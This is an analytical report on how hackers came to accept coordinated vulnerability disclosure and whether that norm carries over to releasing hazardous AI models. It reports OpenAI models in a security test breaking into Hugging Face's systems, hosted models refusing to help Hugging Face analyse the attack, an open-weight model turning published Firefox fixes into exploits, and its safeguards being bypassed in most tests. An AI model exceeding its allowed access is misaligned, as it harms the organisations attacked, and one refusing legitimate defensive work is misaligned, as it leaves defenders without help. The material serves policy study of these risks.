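| Public credit | 53% |
| Money | 15% |

Only 58% of researchers said vendors had told them about the fix. More than nine in ten wanted some deadline for the repair, but among those who expected a timetable, just 18% thought the vendor should keep to it regardless of the bug's circumstances. Most researchers seem to have cared less about the exact date than about whether the vendor took them seriously.

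### The power to publish

If researchers delay publication as their side of a bargain, we would expect them to publish when vendors don't keep the other side. More than a quarter of the researchers in NTIA's survey had published a vulnerability because a response deadline had passed, and another 20% had seriously considered it. Researchers who were merely deferring to vendors would not have done this so often.

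The bargain also suits people with a low opinion of vendors. In *Research Revisited*, Rich (2014) reprinted an argument from 2006, when he worked at Gartner. He admitted that full disclosure "helps the bad guys" but thought many vendors would neglect security without the threat of it. Oliver Lavery, research director at the security company nCircle, made much the same argument in *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*, an article from about 2011 in the trade publication CRN. In his view, companies do whatever they think is best for themselves, and the threat of publication makes fixing the flaw the better choice. Someone who believes this can keep a vulnerability private for three months without trusting the vendor, because the deadline limits how long the vendor can stall.

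The history fits this explanation fairly well. Hackers began publishing exploits when vendors ignored their warnings. They became more patient after 2000, when vendors had started to answer and CERT/CC had set a deadline.

But a threat to publish is useful only to someone who wants the vulnerability fixed. A person who wanted only attention could publish on the first day. The bargain also doesn't explain why 20% had a good excuse to publish but held back. They may have worried about users, or about what colleagues would think of them.

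### Who wrote the rules

If hackers complied because they had helped to write the rules, they should have accepted their own rules and resisted similar ones from outsiders. The events of 2000 to 2003 partly support this. Rain forest puppy revised RFPolicy after hundreds of suggestions from readers, and people remembered it for years. Researchers criticised the guidelines that vendors and security companies wrote in 2003. Yet Christey and Wysopal's similar draft had also failed, even though Wysopal came from the hacker group L0pht, so having a hacker as co-author did not settle who was entitled to define "responsible".

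Coleman and Goerzen write in *Anti-security* that hackers worked with the security industry on disclosure protocols. This presumably gave the people involved a stake in the result. But they were a small group, and many of the people who find vulnerabilities today started long after the protocols were written.

Those later finders could still choose their own terms, because the norm has no official text. CERT/CC and VulnCheck set different deadlines, and anyone else can publish a policy with another. Google wrote its 90-day rule without asking hackers to approve it, but the rule still became a common reference point. People who distrust authority probably care more about being able to set their own deadline than about some hackers having helped with the early drafts.

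Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft, sees no authority behind the rules. In *Microsoft's stance on zero day exploits is a dumpster fire* (2026), he called responsible disclosure processes "made up" and pointed out that ignoring them is legal. But in the same post, he said he did not really support a researcher who was ignoring them.

### Credit and careers

Vendors usually credit finders who cooperate, which Lavery told CRN was "fantastic for helping people build their careers". But credit may not be the main reason finders cooperate, because many who expect nothing in return also do so. In NTIA's survey, one researcher in five expected nothing in return for a report, and only 8% of the sample did not usually coordinate. If the same people answered both questions, at least three in five of those who expected nothing usually coordinated.

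Publishing early could also help a hacker build a career. Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers won acceptance as professionals in the 1990s partly by publishing vulnerabilities openly, along with publicity stunts and work with the media. Waiting became better for a hacker's reputation only when employers and vendors came to prefer people who waited.

Employment may have mattered more than credit. By 2016, 42% of the researchers in NTIA's survey did research for a for-profit organisation. An employee who publishes early can lose their job, or embarrass their employer as Ormandy did in 2010. Colleagues can also punish researchers by cutting ties with them. Jose Nazario, a research manager at the security company Arbor Networks, told CRN that he had "severed professional ties" with researchers who gave vendors only a few days, or who announced bugs on a Friday afternoon.

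### SandboxEscaper

Penalties like Nazario's work only if the target wants to stay on good terms with the field. On 27 August 2018 a researcher who called herself SandboxEscaper tweeted about a Windows zero-day, with a working exploit on GitHub. She seemed frustrated with Microsoft's process for reporting bugs, according to PCrisk's *PowerPool exploiting Window's Zero-Day*. The security company ESET then saw a group called PowerPool use the exploit in targeted attacks. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability a little over two weeks after the tweet. By Christmas she had released two more zero-days, the last of which Microsoft did not fix until May 2019, according to Sophos.

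It is hard to say how much this harmed her. Her Twitter account disappeared soon after the first tweet, but PCrisk could not tell whether Twitter had suspended it or she had deleted it. In May 2019 she uploaded another batch and wrote, "I like burning bridges", as Townsend reported. She expressed a good deal of despair on her blog at the time, so she may not have cared much about professional disapproval.

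Beaumont says that Microsoft later hired the researcher who had published the zero-days, and that she did good work. Hiring her may have been a sensible way to prevent more such releases, but it did not penalize her for the earlier ones. Other researchers could have concluded that publishing without warning does not end a career.

### GitHub and the ProxyLogon exploit

In March 2021 attackers, including several groups with links to the Chinese state, were breaking into organisations through ProxyLogon, a set of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's email software, Exchange Server. Patches existed, but many organisations had not installed them. The researcher Nguyen Jang posted an exploit for the vulnerabilities on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and GitHub took it down.

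GitHub said its rules prohibited exploits for a recent vulnerability that attackers were actively using. Nguyen answered that the exploit would prompt organisations to patch. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Moussouris agreed that exploits can have this effect, while other analysts said that some small organisations could not patch quickly even under pressure. Matt Graeber, research director at the security company Red Canary, wanted researchers to publish advice for defenders and withhold the exploit code.

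GitHub drew some of the sharpest criticism for removing the exploit code. Dave Kennedy, whose company TrustedSec was helping victims of the attacks, called the removal "huge" because the code targeted Microsoft's own product and a patch was already out. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* also quotes Ormandy, who asked sarcastically whether everyone who used Metasploit, a popular collection of exploits, was an unskilled attacker.

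At the end of April, GitHub published *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), which opened draft rules to comment for 30 days. SecurityWeek reported that researchers disliked the draft too. On 4 June, less than three months after removing Nguyen's posting, GitHub published the final version as *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). In it, GitHub explicitly allowed exploits for research, promised to assume good intentions, and let users appeal removals.

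### Nightmare Eclipse

On 2 April 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse or Chaotic Eclipse published an exploit for a zero-day in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. "I was not bluffing Microsoft," he wrote, according to TechRepublic's *‘BlueHammer’ Exploit Targets Windows, Potentially Impacting 1 Billion+ Devices* (2026). He published five more exploits by late May, and attackers used three of the six before Microsoft patched the flaws. He said Microsoft had refused to communicate, had not paid or credited him for some reports, and had deleted the account he used to report vulnerabilities. Microsoft said nobody had shared the details of these six before publication.

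Microsoft responded on 27 May in *A shared responsibility* (2026), calling such releases "never justifiable". It promised that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity". Microsoft had also disabled the researcher's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub.

Some people saw the researcher as a malicious actor and others saw him as a Robin Hood, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*. Andrew Morris, who founded the security company GreyNoise, called him "extremely petty" in CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away*. But Morris also thought Microsoft had made things worse, and several people were angrier with the company than with the researcher. Beaumont accused it of using its police contacts against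 people who post zero-days. Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, wrote that the world's largest software vendor had to be "the adult in the room". Moussouris said the researcher had broken no rule, because publishing a vulnerability is lawful.

Microsoft backed down within five days. On 1 June, it said it had "no intention to pursue action" against individuals for conducting or publishing security research, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. It added that it would still work with the police when someone broke the law and harmed customers.

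The researcher continued, publishing exploits for other companies' products in early September (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). Later that month he said that he was Abdelhamid Naceri, who had worked at Microsoft's Security Response Center. He then released another Defender exploit (Kovacs, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*), and he was still releasing Windows zero-days in November (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*).

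Burnel (2026) summarises Naceri's account in *Windows Zero-Days*. Microsoft told him in September 2024 that it was dismissing him. An executive wrote that the company's security team feared he had put customers at risk by sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders. Naceri says nobody ever told him who those outsiders were or when it had happened. He turned down a settlement, lost most of his case in a German labour court, spent more than $200,000 on the case and could not find another job. He insists that the releases were a protest about the dismissal and had nothing to do with bounties. Microsoft has not publicly responded to this account.

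Naceri had once cooperated with vendors, and the Zero Day Initiative had credited him with reports since 2020. By 2026 he had lost the things that usually keep a finder cooperative, including his job and his reporting account. Microsoft could take little more from him without going to court, and other researchers objected when it seemed to threaten legal action.

The criticism of GitHub in 2021 may have changed its written policy more than its behaviour. In July 2026 GitHub still said it supported posting exploits for research and would restrict them only in "rare cases of very widespread abuse". Beaumont complained that it kept removing exploits only when they affected Microsoft's products. GitHub may have had other grounds for disabling Naceri's account, but the two decisions look similar.

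### Why companies gave way

In these cases, companies responded to public criticism faster than the people who had published exploits did. Companies depend on researchers for reports, and their customers may see the criticism. The NTIA group sorted the companies in its survey into "more mature" and "less mature" according to their procedures. Among the more mature ones, about four in five said they had a disclosure policy because their customers cared about security, and two-thirds considered it part of their social responsibility.

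A vendor that mistreats researchers can also lose access to them. In 2020 Voatz, which made a mobile voting app, denied flaws that MIT researchers had found and withdrew its legal protections for independent researchers. HackerOne removed the company from its platform (Simpson, 2026, *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*). Nazario had imposed a similar penalty on researchers who published too early.

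Shaming therefore helps keep professionals and companies within the norm. It is much weaker against someone who no longer needs their peers' good opinion. It is also weaker when people in the field disagree about who behaved worse, as happened with Nightmare Eclipse.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Fear of the law is a poor explanation for why hackers complied, because for a long time approaching a vendor was often riskier than publishing. In 2001 a group led by Edward Felten of Princeton withdrew a paper on copy protection for music after the recording industry threatened them under a copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks.

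In July 2005 Michael Lynn planned to show the Black Hat conference how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, which direct traffic across much of the internet. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used. Cisco and his employer, Internet Security Systems, agreed to cancel the talk, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies took him to court, and he settled by agreeing not to discuss the material again. Copies of the slides still spread online, and Cisco's rival Juniper hired him later that year.

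The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs Boston's subway, did no better in August 2008. It persuaded a judge to stop three MIT students from speaking at DEF CON about weaknesses in its fare cards. But the organisers had already handed out the slides, and the authority made a confidential report by the students public by attaching it to a court filing. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order.

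These threats gave finders a reason to publish anonymously or say nothing, since a company can more easily sue someone whose identity it knows. In NTIA's survey, 60% of researchers said that the possibility of legal action made them hesitate to report. Most of them must have usually coordinated despite this fear. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, argues that the fear still does damage because researchers spend time working out the legal risk of reporting.

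A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or prosecute researchers who follow stated rules, removes some of this danger. In 2013 the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre published guidance that encouraged organisations to make such promises and suggested a 60-day limit for software flaws. Dutch prosecutors kept the right to investigate but said they would take a researcher's conduct into account. In the United States, an exemption from copyright law for good-faith security research took effect in October 2016. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for such research under the main computer crime law. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

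The American protections came too late to explain how the norm arose. They may explain why it has lasted, particularly among people with jobs and savings to lose. But a safe harbour covers only researchers who follow its conditions, and it gives someone like Naceri little reason to return to coordinated disclosure.

### Standards and coordinators

The international standards also came late. ISO/IEC 30111, on how a vendor should investigate and repair a vulnerability, appeared in 2013. ISO/IEC 29147, on how a vendor should receive reports and publish advisories, followed in 2014. Both standards, which Moussouris co-edited, are mainly instructions for vendors, so they could affect finders only by making vendors easier to deal with.

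The standards do not seem to have driven the change. They mostly described what experienced vendors were already doing, though a security team could use them to persuade its managers. Only two in five of the more mature companies in NTIA's survey had read the standards, while 76% had worked out their procedures by examining their own practices. Among less mature companies, fewer than one in five had done either. NTIA also cited HackerOne's count that 94% of the world's 2,000 largest public companies had no established way for outsiders to report a vulnerability.

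Coordinators are a better explanation for why the norm held. A finder who distrusts a vendor can report to CERT/CC instead of relying on the vendor or publishing alone. About a quarter of the researchers in NTIA's survey usually worked through some third party, although this includes commercial bounty platforms. CERT/CC became much more useful to sceptics once it committed to publishing even when there was no patch. Before that, handing it a report often meant giving up the threat of publication that made vendors act.

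### The people who went quiet

Rich added a note in 2014 that many bugs now went undisclosed. Some researchers ran companies that sold vulnerabilities to governments and other bidders, and aggressive prosecutions had led others to keep their discoveries to themselves. If enough of the people who disliked the norm sold their findings or kept them secret, compliance would look high among those who remained even if nobody had changed their mind.

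Some of this must have happened. The anti-security hackers did not want to take part in disclosure, and Charlie Miller kept a Safari exploit unreported for a year without anyone noticing. NTIA's sample would have missed most people like them.

But departures cannot explain the whole change. Wysopal went from the L0pht, which shamed vendors with working exploits, to drafting rules that asked finders to be patient. Space Rogue, another L0pht veteran, now objects when companies break embargoes. The field was also attracting newcomers, and Fisher (2003), in *When to Shed Light*, blamed less experienced and less disciplined ones for reports that came out before patches. By 2016 only 4% of NTIA's respondents usually published first. The survey's sampling makes it impossible to say how much behaviour had changed, but many newcomers seem to have learned the norm after they arrived.

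### Which causes the evidence favours

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that international norms spread in stages. A few committed people persuade others. Once enough states have joined, many of the rest follow to protect their reputation, and eventually people take the rule for granted. Their theory is about states, but it helps explain why disapproval did little to stop hackers from publishing in the 1990s. Losing colleagues' respect is a penalty only if most of those colleagues agree with the rule. Criticism could help maintain the norm later, but something else had to bring in the first large group.

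The bargain is the best candidate explanation because it accounts for why the same people who had published exploits became willing to wait, and it predicts when finders stop waiting. In 2026 another researcher, Ammar Askar, said his last dealings with Microsoft's security team had been so bad that he would publish any bugs he found in VS Code, its code editor. He then released an exploit that could steal users' GitHub credentials. Askar had given up on Microsoft, but he could still consistently support coordinated disclosure with other vendors.

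Credit, careers and criticism from colleagues probably come next, because they give professionals a reason to wait even when they could get away with publishing. Authorship seems to have helped mainly by letting the finder control the deadline. Coordinators made the bargain easier to keep, while legal protection and the ISO standards supported a practice that already existed. This ranking is tentative because it rests on one self-selected survey and a few well-known quarrels, and nobody has measured the causes separately.

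Vendors could still undermine the arrangement by treating researchers badly. Moussouris told CyberScoop that coordinated disclosure is "a gift and a grace" from researchers. If vendors forget this, she expects researchers to stop warning them or to adopt fixed deadlines with no allowances. Project Zero adopted a deadline nearly that strict five months later, though because of AI and the number of reports rather than any particular grievance against vendors.

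## Is releasing a hazardous model like publishing an exploit?

People who found vulnerabilities could agree to wait before publishing them, even if they disliked the vendor, because the vendor would use the time to write a patch. When a developer holds back a hazardous model, there may be nobody who can use the delay to prepare a fix. The comparison with exploits is fairly good for models that help people hack, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it, but it is poor for models that help people make a dangerous biological virus, because there is no equivalent of a patch.

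### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

AI researchers were comparing model release to the disclosure of software vulnerabilities well before models could hack. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics made the same comparison. Two master's students at Brown University built a copy to show that attackers could do the same, and one of them objected that people who report software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before publishing them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison was sound.

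They judge a publication by whether it gives more help to people who want to cause harm or to people trying to prevent it. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so a publication could fail this test and still be worthwhile.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the information themselves or got it from one another anyway. It also helps them less if they don't notice it, can't understand it, or lack the money, equipment or skills to use it. A working exploit supplies nearly everything an attacker needs, whereas someone who reads a paper about a pathogen still needs a laboratory.

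Shevlane and Dafoe infer that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. In an AI release, the ideas in the paper help strong researchers who were close to making the discovery themselves, the code helps weaker researchers, and the weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

Defenders may also already know what is published, or be unable to use it. But how much publication helps them depends largely on whether a defence is possible. If it is, publication can bring more people to work on it, and they then have to get it to everyone at risk. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, whereas replacing a lock means sending somebody to the door.

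Disclosing software vulnerabilities tends to help defenders, because vendors can often patch them within weeks and many programs install updates automatically. Keeping a vulnerability secret is also less useful when someone else may find it. Few other dangerous discoveries are so easy to deal with. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. In the 1960s, publishing a centrifuge design for enriching uranium would have been worse still, because it would not have helped anyone protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

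Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was often closer to the lock example. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes be wrong. Companies such as Facebook, which would have to build many of the defences, employed enough AI researchers to make the discoveries themselves, so they would learn less from publication.

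They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would promote misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. AI researchers therefore could not assume that the lessons of software disclosure applied to AI.

### What has changed since 2020

The worry about deception and fake media has been only partly borne out. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that AI-enabled deception has not transformed crime. He notes that AI has been able to help attackers manipulate people for a few years and "the sky has not fallen". But harms of the kind Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind have also occurred. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material,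 according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and no software update can protect the victims.

The comparison with software disclosure is in one respect better now than when Shevlane and Dafoe criticised it in 2020. The models that people argued about then could write text and imitate voices. Some models can now find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so much of the damage they could do is in software security, where Shevlane and Dafoe thought defence was easiest.

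However, patches have become less dependable because AI is shortening the time users have to install them before attackers turn them into exploits. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that coordinated disclosure works only if users have time to install the patch first.

Researchers at Epoch AI tested this danger on the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, access to fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. The model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026.

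Each attack used about $1,000 of computing and took no more than 48 hours, although the team had spent a total of over $100,000 on preparation and testing. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after roughly $100,000 of computing. A published fix can evidently endanger users for a few days, but the size of the risk seems to depend on the product.

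Shevlane and Dafoe treated skill as a barrier to misusing a publication, but the model in this test did most of the work they expected an attacker to do. If a model can read the fix, write the exploit and diagnose its own failures, many more people enter the Goldilocks zone.

Hardware is still a barrier for some of them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the developer of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small hospital could download that model but be unable to run it. But Saxe estimated that eight high-end chips were enough for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and expected criminals to start selling access to such models.

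Attackers also have a shorter wait for an open-weight equivalent of a hosted model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in its 2025 estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure from Epoch, six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

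### The two acts compared

| | Publishing an exploit | Releasing a hazardous model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get a warning | Usually one vendor, sometimes several | For hacking, every vendor whose software the model can attack. For biology, mainly governments and health agencies |
| Whether a fix exists | Usually, within weeks or months | For many software flaws, once someone has found them. For many pathogens, no |
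| Who can apply it | The vendor, then its users | Thousands of vendors and their users |
| Whether publication helps defenders | Yes, they can test and protect their own systems | For hacking, yes, if they can run the model and act on the results. For biology, much less |
| How many harms it enables | Attacks on one product, or on products that share its code | Attacks on many products, through flaws that nobody has found yet |
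| Whether anyone can undo it | No, but a patch removes most of the danger | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not an open-weight one |
| How soon others reach the same point | Anything from days to years | About four to seven months for open-weight models at hacking |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Users, who do not know they are exposed | The developer, which loses sales, and everyone who would have used the model well |

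An exploit stops being very dangerous once people have patched the flaw it uses, but a model can go on to look for other flaws. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The fixes presumably made Firefox safer, but the model is just as dangerous to programs whose maintainers never had access to it.

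The finder of a vulnerability and the developer of a model also have different incentives. A finder exposes someone else's mistake and, by waiting, loses some time and perhaps some credit. A developer that waits is holding back its own product, so it gives up income from something it has spent a great deal to build.

Developers can have commercial reasons to withhold a model as well as to release it. Commey points out that keeping a model on the developer's own servers protects subscription revenue and brings in usage data. The developer gets these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Publishing the weights can also be profitable, for example by winning over programmers or undercutting a rival's product, while other people suffer the misuse. Outsiders therefore have reason to doubt a developer's account of its motives in either case. A finder who doubted a vendor's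 excuses could threaten to publish, but an outsider has no comparable way to test a developer's reasons for withholding a model.

### Hacking: time to patch first

Landolt and colleagues analyze the release of a hacking-capable model as a game in which the developer decides how long defenders should have the model before attackers do. Defenders then race attackers over each vulnerability. An attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find it and write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine more weeks to install.

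Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chances for an attacker with Mythos Preview at 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building the exploit. A step with weekly probability *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so the two steps together take about seven weeks. A defender with the same model would need about ten weeks to ship a patch, so releasing it to both at once lets the attacker finish first. An attacker limited to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, would need almost twelve weeks. A defender with early access to Mythos Preview would then usually ship first, though many users would still be installing the patch when the exploit was ready.

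In this model, defenders gain little when both sides get the same, more capable AI. As the shared AI improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and defenders' losses hardly change. Giving defenders a head start does help. With two vulnerabilities at stake, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

The number of days deserves little weight. With one vulnerability instead of two, the best head start is only 12 weeks. Nobody knows how much a developer loses from a week's delay, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value at which the answer was not obvious. The language model GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances from test results, playing five different experts. Its estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 29% chance per week of turning a shipped patch into an exploit already looks low, because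 GLM-5.3 did something similar with Firefox in two days. The qualitative result seems more reliable, because it follows from defenders having more steps to complete.

But attackers may not stay a generation behind for 168 days. Commey's model allows for this by letting them obtain a substitute at any time, whether by stealing the model, training their own or downloading a rival's. Suppose defenders finish their protection at an average rate of *d* per year, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of *s*, and the head start lasts *w* years. The chance that defenders finish before the attackers have a substitute and before the head start ends is:

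*d* / (*d* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *s*)*w*))

If defenders and attackers each need six months on average, a six-month head start works about 43% of the time. If defenders need only one month, it works about 86% of the time. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years and attackers take three months. A one-year head start then works only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help.

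The formula treats protection as a single event, but in practice some vendors will finish their fixes and others won't. It still suggests that during a delay, a developer should count how many of the important flaws have fixes and how many people have installed them. How far both have progressed before access widens matters more than the date on which it does.

### Biology: no vendor to warn

Delay helps much less if a model's main danger is that it could help someone make a pathogen. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and that there is still no vaccine for HIV. Even when a vaccine is possible, people have to develop it, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year, which was a record. A developer that waits 168 days before releasing a hacking model can expect vendors to have removed some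 of the flaws it would find, but after the same wait for a biology model, people would be about as vulnerable to a new virus as before.

A biology model leaves an attacker with more to do than a software exploit does. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether the model supplies everything the attack needs, and it cannot supply a laboratory or manual skill. But models are getting good at the practical knowledge that written instructions leave out. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on that knowledge and on troubleshooting experiments. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. An attacker using a model that scores well would still be some way from a working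 weapon, but the scores suggest that lack of practical knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle.

These models would help defenders too. The same troubleshooting advice could speed up work on a vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be right when researchers can develop a treatment in reasonable time. But knowing about the danger does not lead directly to removing it. A doctor who learns how someone could make a virus more infectious does not usually learn how to stop it.

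Restraint in biology would therefore have to limit what the model knows and who can use it, more than when it comes out. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* considers a more robust protection for open-weight models. This is roughly like CERT/CC's practice of publishing vulnerabilities without exploits. A developer can also let only biologists whose identity it has checked use the dangerous abilities of a hosted model. But *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a test of when models should refuse biological requests, finds little guidance on how to do this. Most policies assume that either everyone has access or nobody does.

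### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that defenders need the best tools and that restrictions mostly keep those tools from them. Saxe thinks defenders have advantages because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, which lets them check it with AI before anyone else sees it. He also thinks skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means.

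*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that gives this argument some support. OpenAI models that were taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company during the analysis.

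Commey replies that a defender in this position needs a model it can run privately, which doesn't require giving the model to everyone. A developer could give vetted organisations a private copy in advance, or offer an emergency mode that relaxes the safeguards for identified responders. Either would have helped Hugging Face. But someone would have had to set it up beforehand, and small organisations are likely to be left off any list of approved users, whereas they could use open weights without approval.

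Much of Saxe's argument also supports wide access to hosted models more than it supports open weights. He expects attackers to avoid hosted models because the developer can watch and block them. In another post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe explains that before GLM-5.2 came out, criminals who used a capable model risked leaving a record of their methods and targets with its developer. After the release, they could run one in private. He still wants American companies to publish more weights, partly because he thinks it risky for them to abandon that market.

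Releasing weights also allows independent study. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, is possible only with the weights, and researchers can repeat an experiment years later because nobody can alter or withdraw their copy. A developer could lend the weights to selected researchers under an agreement. That would be safer, but the developer would choose its own examiners and might exclude those who expected to find embarrassing faults. A reasonable compromise may be to publish the weights of models whose abilities are already common and arrange outside access to the most hazardous ones.

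### How much risk does one more release add?

The most influential argument for open release is that a new model adds little risk if people can already do the same things with existing tools. Developers call the change in risk compared with some baseline "marginal risk". In June 2026, when American officials and companies were worried about Mythos, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it.

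The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on who already has the tools. Commey distinguishes well-equipped attackers, who can probably get a substitute, from casual ones, who mostly can't. At his illustrative rates, well-equipped attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year if the developer withholds its model, so release raises their chance of having the ability by only 39 percentage points. A casual attacker with no other source gains the whole ability from release. Even if researchers could already find the bugs, casual attackers may not have been able to.

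Safeguards on open weights may stop some casual attackers, though experts can remove them. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also carried out their Firefox attacks without triggering a refusal.

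Few developers have measured the baseline well. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with what is already available. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it did compare the model with other open-weight ones, and judged the added biological and hacking risk to be small. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it also warned that a series of such releases could make the total risk high without any single large step. If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to boiling a frog. Google DeepMind changed its safety framework to let the company justify releasing a model by its added risk relative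 to competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a lower score for this change.

The release of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a test. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the autumn of 2026 that its weights had been public for over a month without the disaster some people had predicted from such a model. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. After a wave of severe vulnerabilities in October, including PHP2Shell, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view that open release would speed up existing problems rather than create a new kind, but admitted he was nervous. He also noted that an exploit is only one stage of an attack, since someone who can break into Firefox still has to get people to visit the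 page that carries the exploit.

Lambert's evidence is more informative about GLM-5.3 than about Mythos Preview. When the weights of GLM-5.3 came out in August, selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for over four months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Some were still unfixed in August, but attackers in April would have had many more to exploit. A September without serious attacks could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the defenders' head start worked.

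Researchers also disagree about whether a developer may take into account what its rivals will do. Commey includes rivals' releases among the ways an attacker could get a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave them out and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Commey's method is right for predicting what a single release will do, but Shevlane and Dafoe's is better for deciding what the norm should be, since every developer could otherwise excuse itself by pointing to the next developer.

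A norm of restraint is harder to maintain in AI than in computer security. Someone who publishes a vulnerability early usually exposes one flaw, which the vendor can patch. If a single developer publishes the weights of a hazardous model, anyone with the hardware to run it can use its capabilities, even if other developers have held back.

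## What happened when AI developers delayed or limited a release?

In 2026 developers tried to hold back dangerous abilities by giving a model only to selected defenders, postponing the release of weights, removing attack material from training and keeping discoveries private. The longest of these restrictions gave defenders nearly five months before anyone could download a roughly similar model. In that time defenders found thousands of vulnerabilities, but where public counts exist, maintainers had fixed only a small fraction.

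### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

The two students at Brown published their copy in August, after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For the last two and a half months of OpenAI's delay, anyone could download a similar model.

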